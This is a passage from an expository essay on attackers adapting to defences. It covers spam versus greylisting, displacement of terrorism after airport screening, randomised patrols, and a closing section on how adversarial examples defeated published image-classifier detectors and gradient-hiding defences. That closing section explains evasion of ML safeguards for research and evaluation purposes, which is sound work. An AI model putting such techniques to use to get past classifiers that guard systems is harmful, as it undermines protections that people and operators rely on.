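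Kelihos had almost certainly adapted. It never retried in less than 300 seconds, which is the default wait in Postgrey, a popular greylisting program. Cutting the wait to 5 seconds did not make its messages arrive any sooner. With a six-hour wait, Kelihos retried in bursts after 5 to 10 minutes, about 80 minutes and almost a day, and eventually delivered its spam. Pagani and colleagues considered whether these late successes were a second batch of spam to the same recipients, which a greylisting server would treat as a retry. They left a few addresses unprotected, saw only one message arrive there, and concluded that Kelihos was resending the original.

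A longer wait therefore does not stop spam from a program that queues and retries its messages. It only delays the spam, along with legitimate mail.

The evidence of adaptation to nolisting is weaker. Cutwail skipped the first server, as critics of nolisting had said spammers would, but the experiment cannot show why its programmers did this. Darkmailer got through simply by following the standard. Greylisting and nolisting worked so well together because each family's programmers had found a way past only one of them. Both solutions were already in use, and a programmer who combined them in one program would have beaten both measures.

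### Delayed and lost mail

Greylisting also delays legitimate mail. On the mail server of a computer science department in Milan, with a minimum wait of five minutes, Pagani and colleagues found that only half of the greylisted messages that got through arrived within ten minutes. Some took more than 50 minutes. The logs did not separate legitimate mail from spam, so the researchers also sent messages from ten large webmail services to a server with a six-hour wait. Eight services got their message through. AOL stopped retrying after about half an hour, and the Chinese service QQ after less than three and a half hours. Six hours is far longer than a normal wait, but five of the ten services also switched IP addresses between attempts, with Gmail using seven. A greylisting server may treat a retry from a new address as a new sender and reject the message again.

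Much of the delay depends on the sender's settings. The common mail programs Exim and Exchange wait 15 minutes by default before their first retry, so their mail is 15 minutes late whether the greylisting server is set to a minimum of one minute or five. Kucherawy and Crocker warn that some programs wait an hour or more, and that some legitimate senders never retry, so their messages are lost. They suggest exempting known senders, which leaves only a small proportion of mail delayed. Pagani and colleagues consider a list of exemptions essential for webmail services. However, a spammer can then avoid greylisting by sending from an exempt service.

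Nolisting has fewer drawbacks, though it can block a few small programs that send automatic notifications and try only one server. Pagani and colleagues scanned the internet twice, two months apart, and found about 133,000 domains, or 0.52%, whose first mail server was down both times while the second worked. Some of these may have had a broken server that nobody repaired.

### Reports from the 2020s

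Operators disagree about whether greylisting still works. In October 2024, Greg Woods, who had managed mail servers for several small internet providers, advised other users of the NetBSD operating system to turn it off, saying that spammers had adapted long ago. Fath (2024), who runs a server at the Technical University of Darmstadt, replied that its logs still showed plenty of hit-and-run mail programs that greylisting discouraged. A third operator agreed and reported that setting different waits for different classes of sender blocked a lot of spam with little delay to good mail.

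Woods (2024), in *Re: 2. Greylisting*, answered that such impressions prove little. A greylisting server usually turns a sender away before receiving the message, so the operator cannot tell whether a machine that returns is retrying the old message or sending a new one. The operator also cannot tell how much of the rejected spam the other filters would have caught. Woods thought the only way to be certain was to switch greylisting off and compare. Kucherawy and Crocker propose something similar, in which the server accepts the mail but records what greylisting would have done. Woods had stopped using greylisting around 2007, and pointed out that it has become more disruptive since. So many websites now send confirmation messages that expire within minutes, and a traveller changing a flight on the way to the airport, for example, cannot wait for a retry.

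Hansteen (2025), by contrast, still uses greylisting after some twenty years. Hansteen combines it with invented addresses that no honest sender would write to, which numbered 5.6 million by August 2025. Any machine that tries one goes on a blacklist for 24 hours. When Hansteen first installed greylisting and imported blacklists, the fan of the overworked mail server went quiet. That is good evidence that the combination reduced the server's work at the time, but it does not show how much greylisting alone contributes today. Hansteen also describes how e-mail has moved from small organisations' own servers to a few very large providers.

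Some spammers now send through residential proxies, which route their traffic through other people's home connections. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), a study of such traffic, found that receiving servers rejected 76% of the spam messages that senders managed to transmit. Content filters accounted for 69% of the rejections and blacklists for 30%. Greylisting was not among the causes, although it may have stopped some of the connections that failed earlier. Proxies let a spammer change IP address quickly, which helps against blacklists but is a handicap against greylisting, because the retry has to come from the same address as the first attempt.

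### Why many spammers did not adapt

A spammer loses very little when one message fails. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) cites a campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,800, or $8 per million. *Slightly OT* (Mikesell, 2005) quotes a manager of large legitimate mailings who complained that greylisting burdened honest senders but hardly affected spammers, who work with percentages and don't mind losing one recipient.

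Florêncio and Herley put the economics into a formula in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*. They consider an attacker who goes after N people at once, without knowing in advance who is vulnerable. The expected profit is

U = (1 − s) · Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N),

where pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, Gᵢ is the gain if it does, s is the chance that somebody else, such as a bank, stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N people. The attack is worth making only if U is positive and no other attack would bring in more.

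Their example of a dog's name used as a bank password shows how quickly an attacker's average gain can shrink. Suppose 1% of customers use such a password, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers, and it can find the bank user name for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same accounts and must share the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker then gains an average of a millionth of a dollar per person attacked, which is less than the spam campaign earned per message.

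Attackers can also pass up a profitable attack because an easier one pays better. Florêncio and Herley mention a clever method of making a European card terminal accept a stolen card without the right PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, since the terminals also accepted American cards, which needed no PIN.

The same reasoning applies to a spammer who is deciding whether to add retries. If a share g of N messages goes to greylisting servers, each message earns v on average, each retry costs c, and changing the software costs F, then adapting pays only if

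gN(v − c) > F.

Suppose 5% of the addresses are behind greylisting, adapting costs the spammer $1,000, and the retries themselves cost nothing (the 5% and the $1,000 are invented). At $8 per million messages, adapting would gain the spammer $140 on a campaign of 350 million, so it would take about seven such campaigns to recover the cost. This probably overstates the gain, since the retried messages still have to pass the other filters.

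Retries also take up a spammer's capacity. An infected computer can send only so many messages before its owner cleans it or it ends up on a blacklist, and each retry takes the place of a message to a new address. As long as plenty of unprotected addresses remain, the spammer usually does better to move on. Greylisting then protects the people whose mail servers use it without reducing the spam that everyone else receives.

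This economic explanation shows why failing to adapt can be sensible, but it does not predict well which spammers will adapt. Changing the software costs roughly the same for a large botnet as for a small one, so the largest should adapt first. Yet Cutwail sent more spam than Kelihos and did not retry. Its programmers may have faced higher costs, or they may never have calculated whether the change was worthwhile.

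### When the economics no longer protects

This argument does not cover targeted attackers. An attacker who wants one particular person's account does not depend on the average gain across many victims, and will look for that person's weakest defence. In slides on Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Roitzsch calculates how much such a victim must be worth. The $2,800 from the spam campaign buys 386 hours of labour at the minimum wage. At one hour per victim, the attacker reaches 386 people instead of 350 million, so each must bring in about 900,000 times as much to break even. Someone willing to spend an hour on a victim will not mind a five-minute delay, and may not even notice it if they use an ordinary webmail account, because the provider retries the message for them.

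Wide adoption would also give spammers more reason to adapt. If every address in the example were behind greylisting, a spammer who did not adapt would lose the whole $2,800, and adding retries would pay for itself within the first campaign. In 2003 a critic on the researchers' mailing list asked what would happen if everyone used greylisting, but was worried about the load on very large mail servers, which would have to queue and resend so much mail. Harris replied that most of the load would come in the first few days, before servers had learned to recognise each other. Neither point concerns spammers' incentives. Now that a few providers handle so much of the world's mail, adapting could become worthwhile almost immediately if one of them adopted greylisting.

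Finally, AI may make it cheaper for spammers to adapt. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 argument by Carlini and colleagues that if AI makes it cheap to find and exploit software flaws, attackers will target thousands of minor programs that were not worth attacking before. Adding a queue to a spam program is a much simpler job. If the change cost $10 instead of $1,000, the spammer in the example would recover the money after 25 million messages instead of 2.5 billion. The cost of keeping an IP address until the retry would remain, so greylisting might still deter spammers who change addresses constantly.

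Administrators who rely on spammers not bothering to get past greylisting or nolisting need to know when that changes. Pagani and colleagues asked antivirus companies to state in their annual reports which of the leading spam programs could get past each measure. The companies already analysed these programs, so the extra work would be small, and administrators could drop either measure once it no longer justified the delays and extra traffic.

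## Attackers who change target after screening

A government has to protect airports, embassies and diplomats, whereas the operator of a greylisting server can ignore spam diverted to other people's addresses. If airport screening drives attackers to embassies, it will still look like a complete success in the airports' own records, so a researcher who wants to know whether screening made people safer has to count attacks of every kind.

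### Metal detectors and hijackings

According to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*, hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States during a five-year wave that ended in 1972. Passengers could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and very few went through a metal detector. On 5 January 1973, physical screening became compulsory for everyone. Later that year, Time's *American Notes* reported that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner in the previous five months.

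Other things had changed as well. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, notes that courts sentenced nearly half of all captured hijackers in 1972 to 1974, to an average of almost 30 years. Seven of the 68 most recent hijackers had died during the attempt, whereas none had before the third quarter of 1971. The authorities also caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976. Using a statistical model that allowed for some of these differences, Landes estimated that there would have been at least 2.7 more hijackings per quarter without the new screening. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, compared how several measures affected the chance of a new attempt over time. They too found that attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints had made capture more certain.

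The evidence that screening reduced hijackings is good, but a study of hijackings alone cannot show what would-be hijackers did instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler examined this by counting several types of transnational terrorist attack in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. The types included hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold the people inside.

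They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, and intervention analysis adds a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. With one policy and a memory of one quarter, the model is

y(t) = a + A·y(t−1) + c·z(t) + e(t).

y(t) lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter t, z(t) is the policy switch, a is a list of constants and e(t) is the unexplained remainder. The list c gives the policy's immediate effect on each type. The matrix A describes how attacks of one type in one quarter affect attacks of every type in the next. The long-run effect of the policy is (I − A)⁻¹·c, where I is the identity matrix.

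Suppose metal detectors immediately prevent 10 hijackings and cause 2 extra kidnappings a quarter, and each hijacking prevented in one quarter leads to 0.2 more kidnappings in the next. The long-run increase in kidnappings is then 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 a quarter. Modelling hijackings and kidnappings separately would leave out this link.

Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, barricade missions and assassinations. They later estimated that hijackings immediately fell by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-takings rose by about 4 a quarter at first and just over 5 in the long run. Hijackings before 2001 rarely killed anyone, so the move to other methods may have made terrorism deadlier. In an updated analysis, attacks with casualties rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 in the long run.

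Fortifying embassies similarly reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, since diplomats still had to leave the building. Attackers can also change when they strike. After American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests rose steeply and then fell well below their usual level for a while, leaving the average unchanged. Enders and Sandler interpret this as terrorists bringing forward attacks they had already planned and then needing time to rebuild their resources. An official who looked only at the quiet months could easily have concluded that the raid had reduced attacks.

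### How many attacks moved

Estimates of how many hijackings were replaced by other attacks differ considerably. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one replacement, so the total number of terrorist incidents stayed the same. The figures of 12 and 4 imply that other hostage-takings replaced only about a third of the hijackings. Both could be true if the remaining attackers switched to methods that don't involve hostages, such as assassination.

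Whether a partial shift is worth accepting depends on how harmful the new attacks are. If a measure prevents one attack, a share d of such attacks moves elsewhere, and each displaced attack does h times as much harm as the original, the net reduction in harm is

1 − d·h.

If one other attack replaces every three hijackings that screening prevents, screening reduces total harm as long as the replacement attacks are less than three times as harmful as hijackings. If another attack replaces every prevented hijacking, screening reduces total harm only if the replacements are less harmful than hijackings.

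In a 2006 review of the evidence on counterterrorism, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found only seven sound evaluations of any measure among more than 20,000 publications. Five of these covered airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that in their pooled results, tighter security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the effect on the total was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions still rates the practice "promising" because its rating covers only hijackings.

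The evidence behind the 6.3 and 6.8 figures is too weak to prove full replacement. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, and Enders and Sandler worked on several of them, so the studies largely count the same attacks. The 6.8 figure also combines bombings, hostage-takings and deaths. Airports around the world installed metal detectors at about the same time, so researchers had no comparison group. Kidnappings may have increased in the 1970s partly for reasons unrelated to airports.

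Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, question whether displacement should be the default assumption. Criminologists have often found that when a measure protects one place, crime also falls in nearby places it did not cover, an effect they call a diffusion of benefits. Hsu and Apel looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors, since these were the groups that had lost an option. They found displacement for some methods, targets and weapons, and diffusion for others. Restricting the study to these groups makes it more convincing than a count of all terrorism, though their database begins in 1970 and covers only three years before screening. START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, which summarises research at the University of Maryland, reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings but did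 not reduce other types of attack, some of which later increased.

Differences between the attackers may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who hijacked an airliner to get to Cuba had few other ways of getting there, and may have given up. A group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners could take hostages almost anywhere. In their survey of game theory and terrorism, Sandler and Siqueira describe defensive policies as making attacks more costly and less likely to succeed. Either effect makes other targets more attractive, but only to attackers who want something those targets can provide.

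Attackers can also switch to targets in other countries. In later work, Enders and Sandler found that transnational terrorism moved from the Americas and Europe towards the Middle East, Africa and Asia after the September 2001 attacks. A country benefits from being a harder target than its neighbours even if the attack just moves to one of them, so governments that decide separately tend to spend more on defence than they would if they decided jointly.

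### Fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices

A government planning for displacement has to predict how attackers will respond to changes in its defences. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not do this in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006 as a basis for later assessments every two years.

The bioterrorism assessment used probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers developed for systems such as power stations. Analysts draw an event tree whose branches are the things that might happen at each stage, give each branch a probability, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The probability that a pump will fail can come from maintenance records. In this assessment, some branches were a terrorist's decisions, such as which weapon to use and what to attack, and the analysts gave these fixed probabilities too, based on expert judgment.

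This makes the tree misleading when the government uses it to evaluate a new defence. Suppose experts believe that terrorists will choose attack X with a probability of 80% and attack Y with a probability of 20%, and that either would do 100 units of harm. If a defence prevents 90% of the harm from X, the tree predicts that the expected harm will fall from 100 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, because it keeps the probabilities fixed. But if the terrorists respond by always choosing Y, the expected harm stays at 100.

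The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review commissioned by DHS, found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the assessment's results, unnecessarily complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. The reviewers also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists, because it did not treat them as intelligent adversaries, and they collected several alternative methods from outside experts. DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates, wording that let it decide which recommendations qualified.

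Others defended the method. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, pointed out that it had guided decisions on industrial safety, environmental protection and medicine for more than 30 years, but acknowledged that its use for terrorism was new and controversial. In a fuller defence in 2010, Ezell and several co-authors argued that expected harm is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine. They said experts could estimate how likely different attacks were by comparing their technical difficulty.

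This has some merit. Technical difficulty limits clever attackers too. A department that has to divide a budget will rely on some estimate of what attackers will do, even an unwritten one, and an explicit estimate is at least open to criticism.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists may react to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whatever they consider most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking would turn out to be right, even a random one.

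Secrecy would prevent both problems, but Brown and Cox give an example in which the attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis. The attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. The attacker prefers B on these figures, so a conventional analysis recommends spending everything on defending against B.

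But the attacker may investigate before choosing. If research can show whether B will work, there is a 60% chance that the attacker finds it will and uses it, and a 40% chance that the attacker finds it won't and turns to A. On average, defending only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while dividing the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The same figures give the expected deaths under three assumptions about what the attacker can find out.

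| What the attacker can find out | All defence on B | Defence divided |
|---|---|---|
| Little about either plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that an attacker chooses A after finding that both plans would work. The defender may not know which row applies. In such cases, Brown and Cox recommend the choice whose worst result is least bad, which here means dividing the defence.

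They also suggest that better information for the attacker can reduce the risk, because an attacker who learns that neither plan will work may not attack. In their example, better information does reduce the number of attacks. But without any defence it also leads to more deaths, because an attacker who can research both plans succeeds 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72% of the time, compared with 60% for one who can research neither.

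Brown and Cox, as Rios and Rios Insua summarise their argument, object to modelling terrorists' actions in essentially the same way as random events. This objection still allows the use of probability, and Brown and Cox themselves accept that analysts could use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker may learn. Analysts mainly need to work out the attacker's choice again for each defence they consider, instead of estimating it once and then comparing defences.

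### Dividing resources against chance and strategy

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how a defender should divide money among sites when facing chance and when facing an opponent. It assumes that each unit of money spent on a site reduces the possible damage there by a constant amount. Under this assumption, the defender does best against chance by concentrating the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect, and against an opponent by spreading it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

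Suppose, for example, that a guard can protect one of two targets each day. A successful attack does 10 units of damage at the more valuable target and 6 at the other, and an attack on the guarded target does none. In the past, 80% of attacks were on the more valuable target. If that continues, always guarding it results in average damage of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 per attack, while always guarding the other results in 0.8 × 10 = 8. Splitting the guard's time gives an average between these, so the guard should protect the more valuable target every day.

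An attacker who notices this will go to the other target, and every attack will then cost 6. The defender can do better by choosing at random each morning. If the guard is at the more valuable target with probability p, an attack there costs 10(1 − p) on average and an attack on the other costs 6p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

10(1 − p) = 6p, which gives p = 0.625.

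The expected loss is then 3.75 wherever the attack comes.

As long as the old pattern of attacks continues, a defender using the random schedule loses 3.75 per attack, compared with 1.2 when always guarding the more valuable target. Always guarding that target results in smaller losses as long as fewer than 62.5% of attacks are on the other one. A defender with good reason to think that few attackers are watching may therefore sensibly leave the guard where it is.

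Golany and colleagues also point out that neither of their policies matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion. With two targets, the random schedule is proportional to value, since 0.625 is 10/16, but this no longer holds when a third target worth 3 is added. A proportional schedule would then put the guard at the most valuable target with a probability of 10/19, and an attack there would cause an average loss of 4.74. The defender does better by ignoring the third target and keeping the original schedule, because an attacker then gets only 3 from the unguarded target and an average of 3.75 from either of the others.

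### Randomised patrols

In the guard example, the defender commits to a schedule and the attacker studies it before acting. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Many models of counterterrorism have the same order of moves. As *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains, the government chooses defensive or offensive measures, and the terrorists plan their campaign in response.

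The attacker may know that p is 0.625 but must not know where the guard will be on the day of the attack. The daily draw has the same role as the secret key of a hash function. An attacker who can see where the guard is and strike immediately will always choose the other target. The average loss per attack under the random schedule is then 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5, which is worse than the loss of 6 if the guard never moves.

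The schedule works even if the attacker observes it inaccurately. Someone who watches for five days has an almost 10% chance of seeing the guard at the more valuable target every day, and may conclude that the guard never moves. The attacker gains nothing by acting on that mistake, because the expected loss is the same at both targets.

A defender who knows what the attacker wants can sometimes reduce the expected loss below 3.75. Suppose the losses are still 10 and 6, but the attacker values the targets at 5 and 6. If the guard is at the first target with a probability of 0.46, the attacker expects 5 × 0.54 = 2.70 from attacking it and 6 × 0.46 = 2.76 from attacking the second. The attacker chooses the second, so the defender's expected loss is 2.76. By announcing the schedule, the defender steers the attacker towards the less damaging target. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker,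 who attacks the first target instead, the expected loss is 5.4. The defender can use the schedule with p = 0.625 without knowing the attacker's preferences.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on Stackelberg games that Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California developed. It scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The police estimated how much an attack on each place would harm them and benefit an attacker. From these estimates, the program calculated probabilities for the checkpoints and patrols, then used them to draw a random schedule. More valuable places received more patrols, but an observer could not predict where the next one would be. People are poor at making random schedules by hand because they tend to fall into patterns.

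Evidence that the patrols prevented attacks is much harder to get. Support for the program came mainly from calculations, experiments in which volunteers played the attacker, and the opinions of officers who used it. The calculations depend on the estimated values. The experiments can show whether people respond to a schedule as the theory predicts, but volunteers have far less at stake and much less time to prepare than a terrorist. Terrorist attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one would be likely under almost any patrol schedule. The game also covered only the roads and terminals the police had entered, so an attacker who went to a different airport would have counted as a success for the patrols.

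## Defences for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to a category such as "dog" or "airplane". Researchers have written hundreds of papers on how to stop attackers from fooling these programs with slightly altered pictures. They can test a defence by attacking the classifier thousands of times and counting how often it fails. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Many had done well in their inventors' own tests, which used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

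### How small changes fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In a well-known demonstration that appears in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. Some adversarial examples still work when printed and photographed with a phone.

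An attacker finds the right change by using the classifier's gradient. It contains one number for each colour value in the picture, showing how much a slight increase in that value would raise or lower the probability of "gibbon". The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises this probability, recomputes the gradient for the new picture, and repeats until the label changes.

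A simplified calculation shows why an attacker's changes affect a classifier more than random noise does. Suppose the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the picture's n colour values, and each weight is either w or −w. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each value by ε mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by εw√n. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights by ε and lowers the others by ε moves the score by εwn, which is √n times as much. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's change has about 388 times the effect of noise of the same size. A classifier can therefore be very reliable on noisy pictures and still fail on a deliberately altered one.

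Researchers normally limit how much the attacker may change an image. L∞ measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most tests use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

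### Ten detectors

By 2017, adversarial examples had proved so hard to classify correctly that several research groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaluated ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its design but had to train a copy on different pictures.

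Any detector should stop the first attacker, but six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, because the inventors had tested them with weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of adversarial examples made by two simple methods. Against a stronger method, it caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. Two of them were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and on MNIST they caught about 98% of those from the first attacker. Carlini and Wagner then treated each classifier and its detector as a single network with an extra category for "adversarial", and searched for pictures that the network would put in the wrong ordinary category. They succeeded every time. The average L2 change to the pictures rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. Even the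 third attacker, with a copy trained on a separate half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time. Of the ten detectors, five added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple pictures.

One of the failed detectors relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the pictures. The border of an MNIST picture is almost always blank, and existing attacks happened to change it slightly. An attacker who knows this can evade the detector by leaving the border alone. The detector's inventors had mistaken a side effect of existing attacks for a property of all adversarial examples. Greylisting similarly relies on how existing spam programs behave.

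The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and a researcher who gave up there would have concluded that the detector worked. A revised attack fooled it 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large, though still too small for people to see.

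### Hidden gradients

Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for future defences. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Several of them used randomness. All nine had evidence, but no mathematical proof, that they could withstand an attacker with full access.

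Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks that followed the gradient failed because it was missing, random or too distorted to use. Athalye and his colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly with new attacks that stayed within the limits each defence's inventors had set for attackers.

| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy in the inventors' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
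|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | brightness in steps | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the picture from patches | steps and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | a very long computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces smooth brightness values with steps, so a tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to alter the image. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient from a smooth approximation of the steps. Against the random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack that covered a larger set of random patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

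OpenAI's article uses a thought experiment to show why hiding the gradient does not remove the weakness. Suppose a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A small change to the picture changes these figures slightly, so the attacker can see which changes bring it closer to being labelled "cat". If the classifier reports only "airplane", the attacker loses this information, but the classifier still labels the same altered pictures "cat".

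When a defence hides a classifier's gradient, the attacker can also train a substitute classifier that has a usable gradient and find adversarial examples for that. These often fool the protected classifier too, so hiding its gradient does not reliably protect it.

An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with less access can, so if a less informed attack works better, the full-access attack was not the strongest possible. In its inventors' own tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against an attack with full access, but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different classifier.

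By 2020, inventors of new defences commonly tried to write adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the inventors had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the particular defence. The thirteen illustrate different approaches, so they do not show what share of all defences would fail. But an inventor's failure to break their own defence can be weak evidence that it works, since inventors have little reason to keep trying once an attack has failed. Language-model developers later had the same problem.

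### Adversarial training

The two defences in the 2018 study that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from correctly labelled adversarial examples. OpenAI had warned a year earlier that adversarial training could accidentally hide the gradient. The version by Madry and colleagues avoided this by using a strong attack during training. It still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the attacker could change each value by up to 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues could not refute its inventors' claims.

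Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to make the average error small. Adversarial training chooses them to minimise

E[ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is any change within the limit. At each step, an attack searches for the most damaging δ against the current weights, and the training program then adjusts the weights to classify x + δ correctly. The next attack starts from the new weights, so the opponent adapts throughout training. The two neural-network detectors from 2017 had also learned from adversarial examples, but from a set made in advance against the unprotected classifier.

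How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. The network with thermometer encoding was trained against a weaker attack, and its 30% accuracy was well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

The search for δ slows training. With a three-step attack, each update takes about four gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Depending on the test, the adversarially trained models' average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower.

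The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack, a large improvement on the 47% of 2018. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, but an ordinary model gets almost none right under a strong attack. If q is the share of pictures that attackers have altered, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

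75.28q > 5.9(1 − q),

which means q must be above about 7%. A company that expects fewer attacks, and for which all mistakes are equally costly, would do better with the ordinary model.

The 75.28% figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They search for a different change for each model and picture, but their design stays the same for every defence, so a defence that hides its gradient could still score too high. For this reason, RobustBench, the robustness ranking that Bunzel used, restricts which models can enter.

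Adversarial training does not prove that a classifier is robust, and it may not protect against kinds of change that the training did not include. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on L∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Larger images are also harder to protect. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four leading ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of only 42% to 62% under AutoAttack, even though the changes were limited to half the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10.

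Reznik and colleagues also tested these classifiers on pictures outside the limit. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of the classifiers put in different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because every choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore still differ from people in ways that an attacker who is free to make any picture might exploit.

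### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in 2019, does come with a proof. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the leading category with probability at least pA and any other category with probability at most pB, no change with an L2 length below

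R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the winner. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

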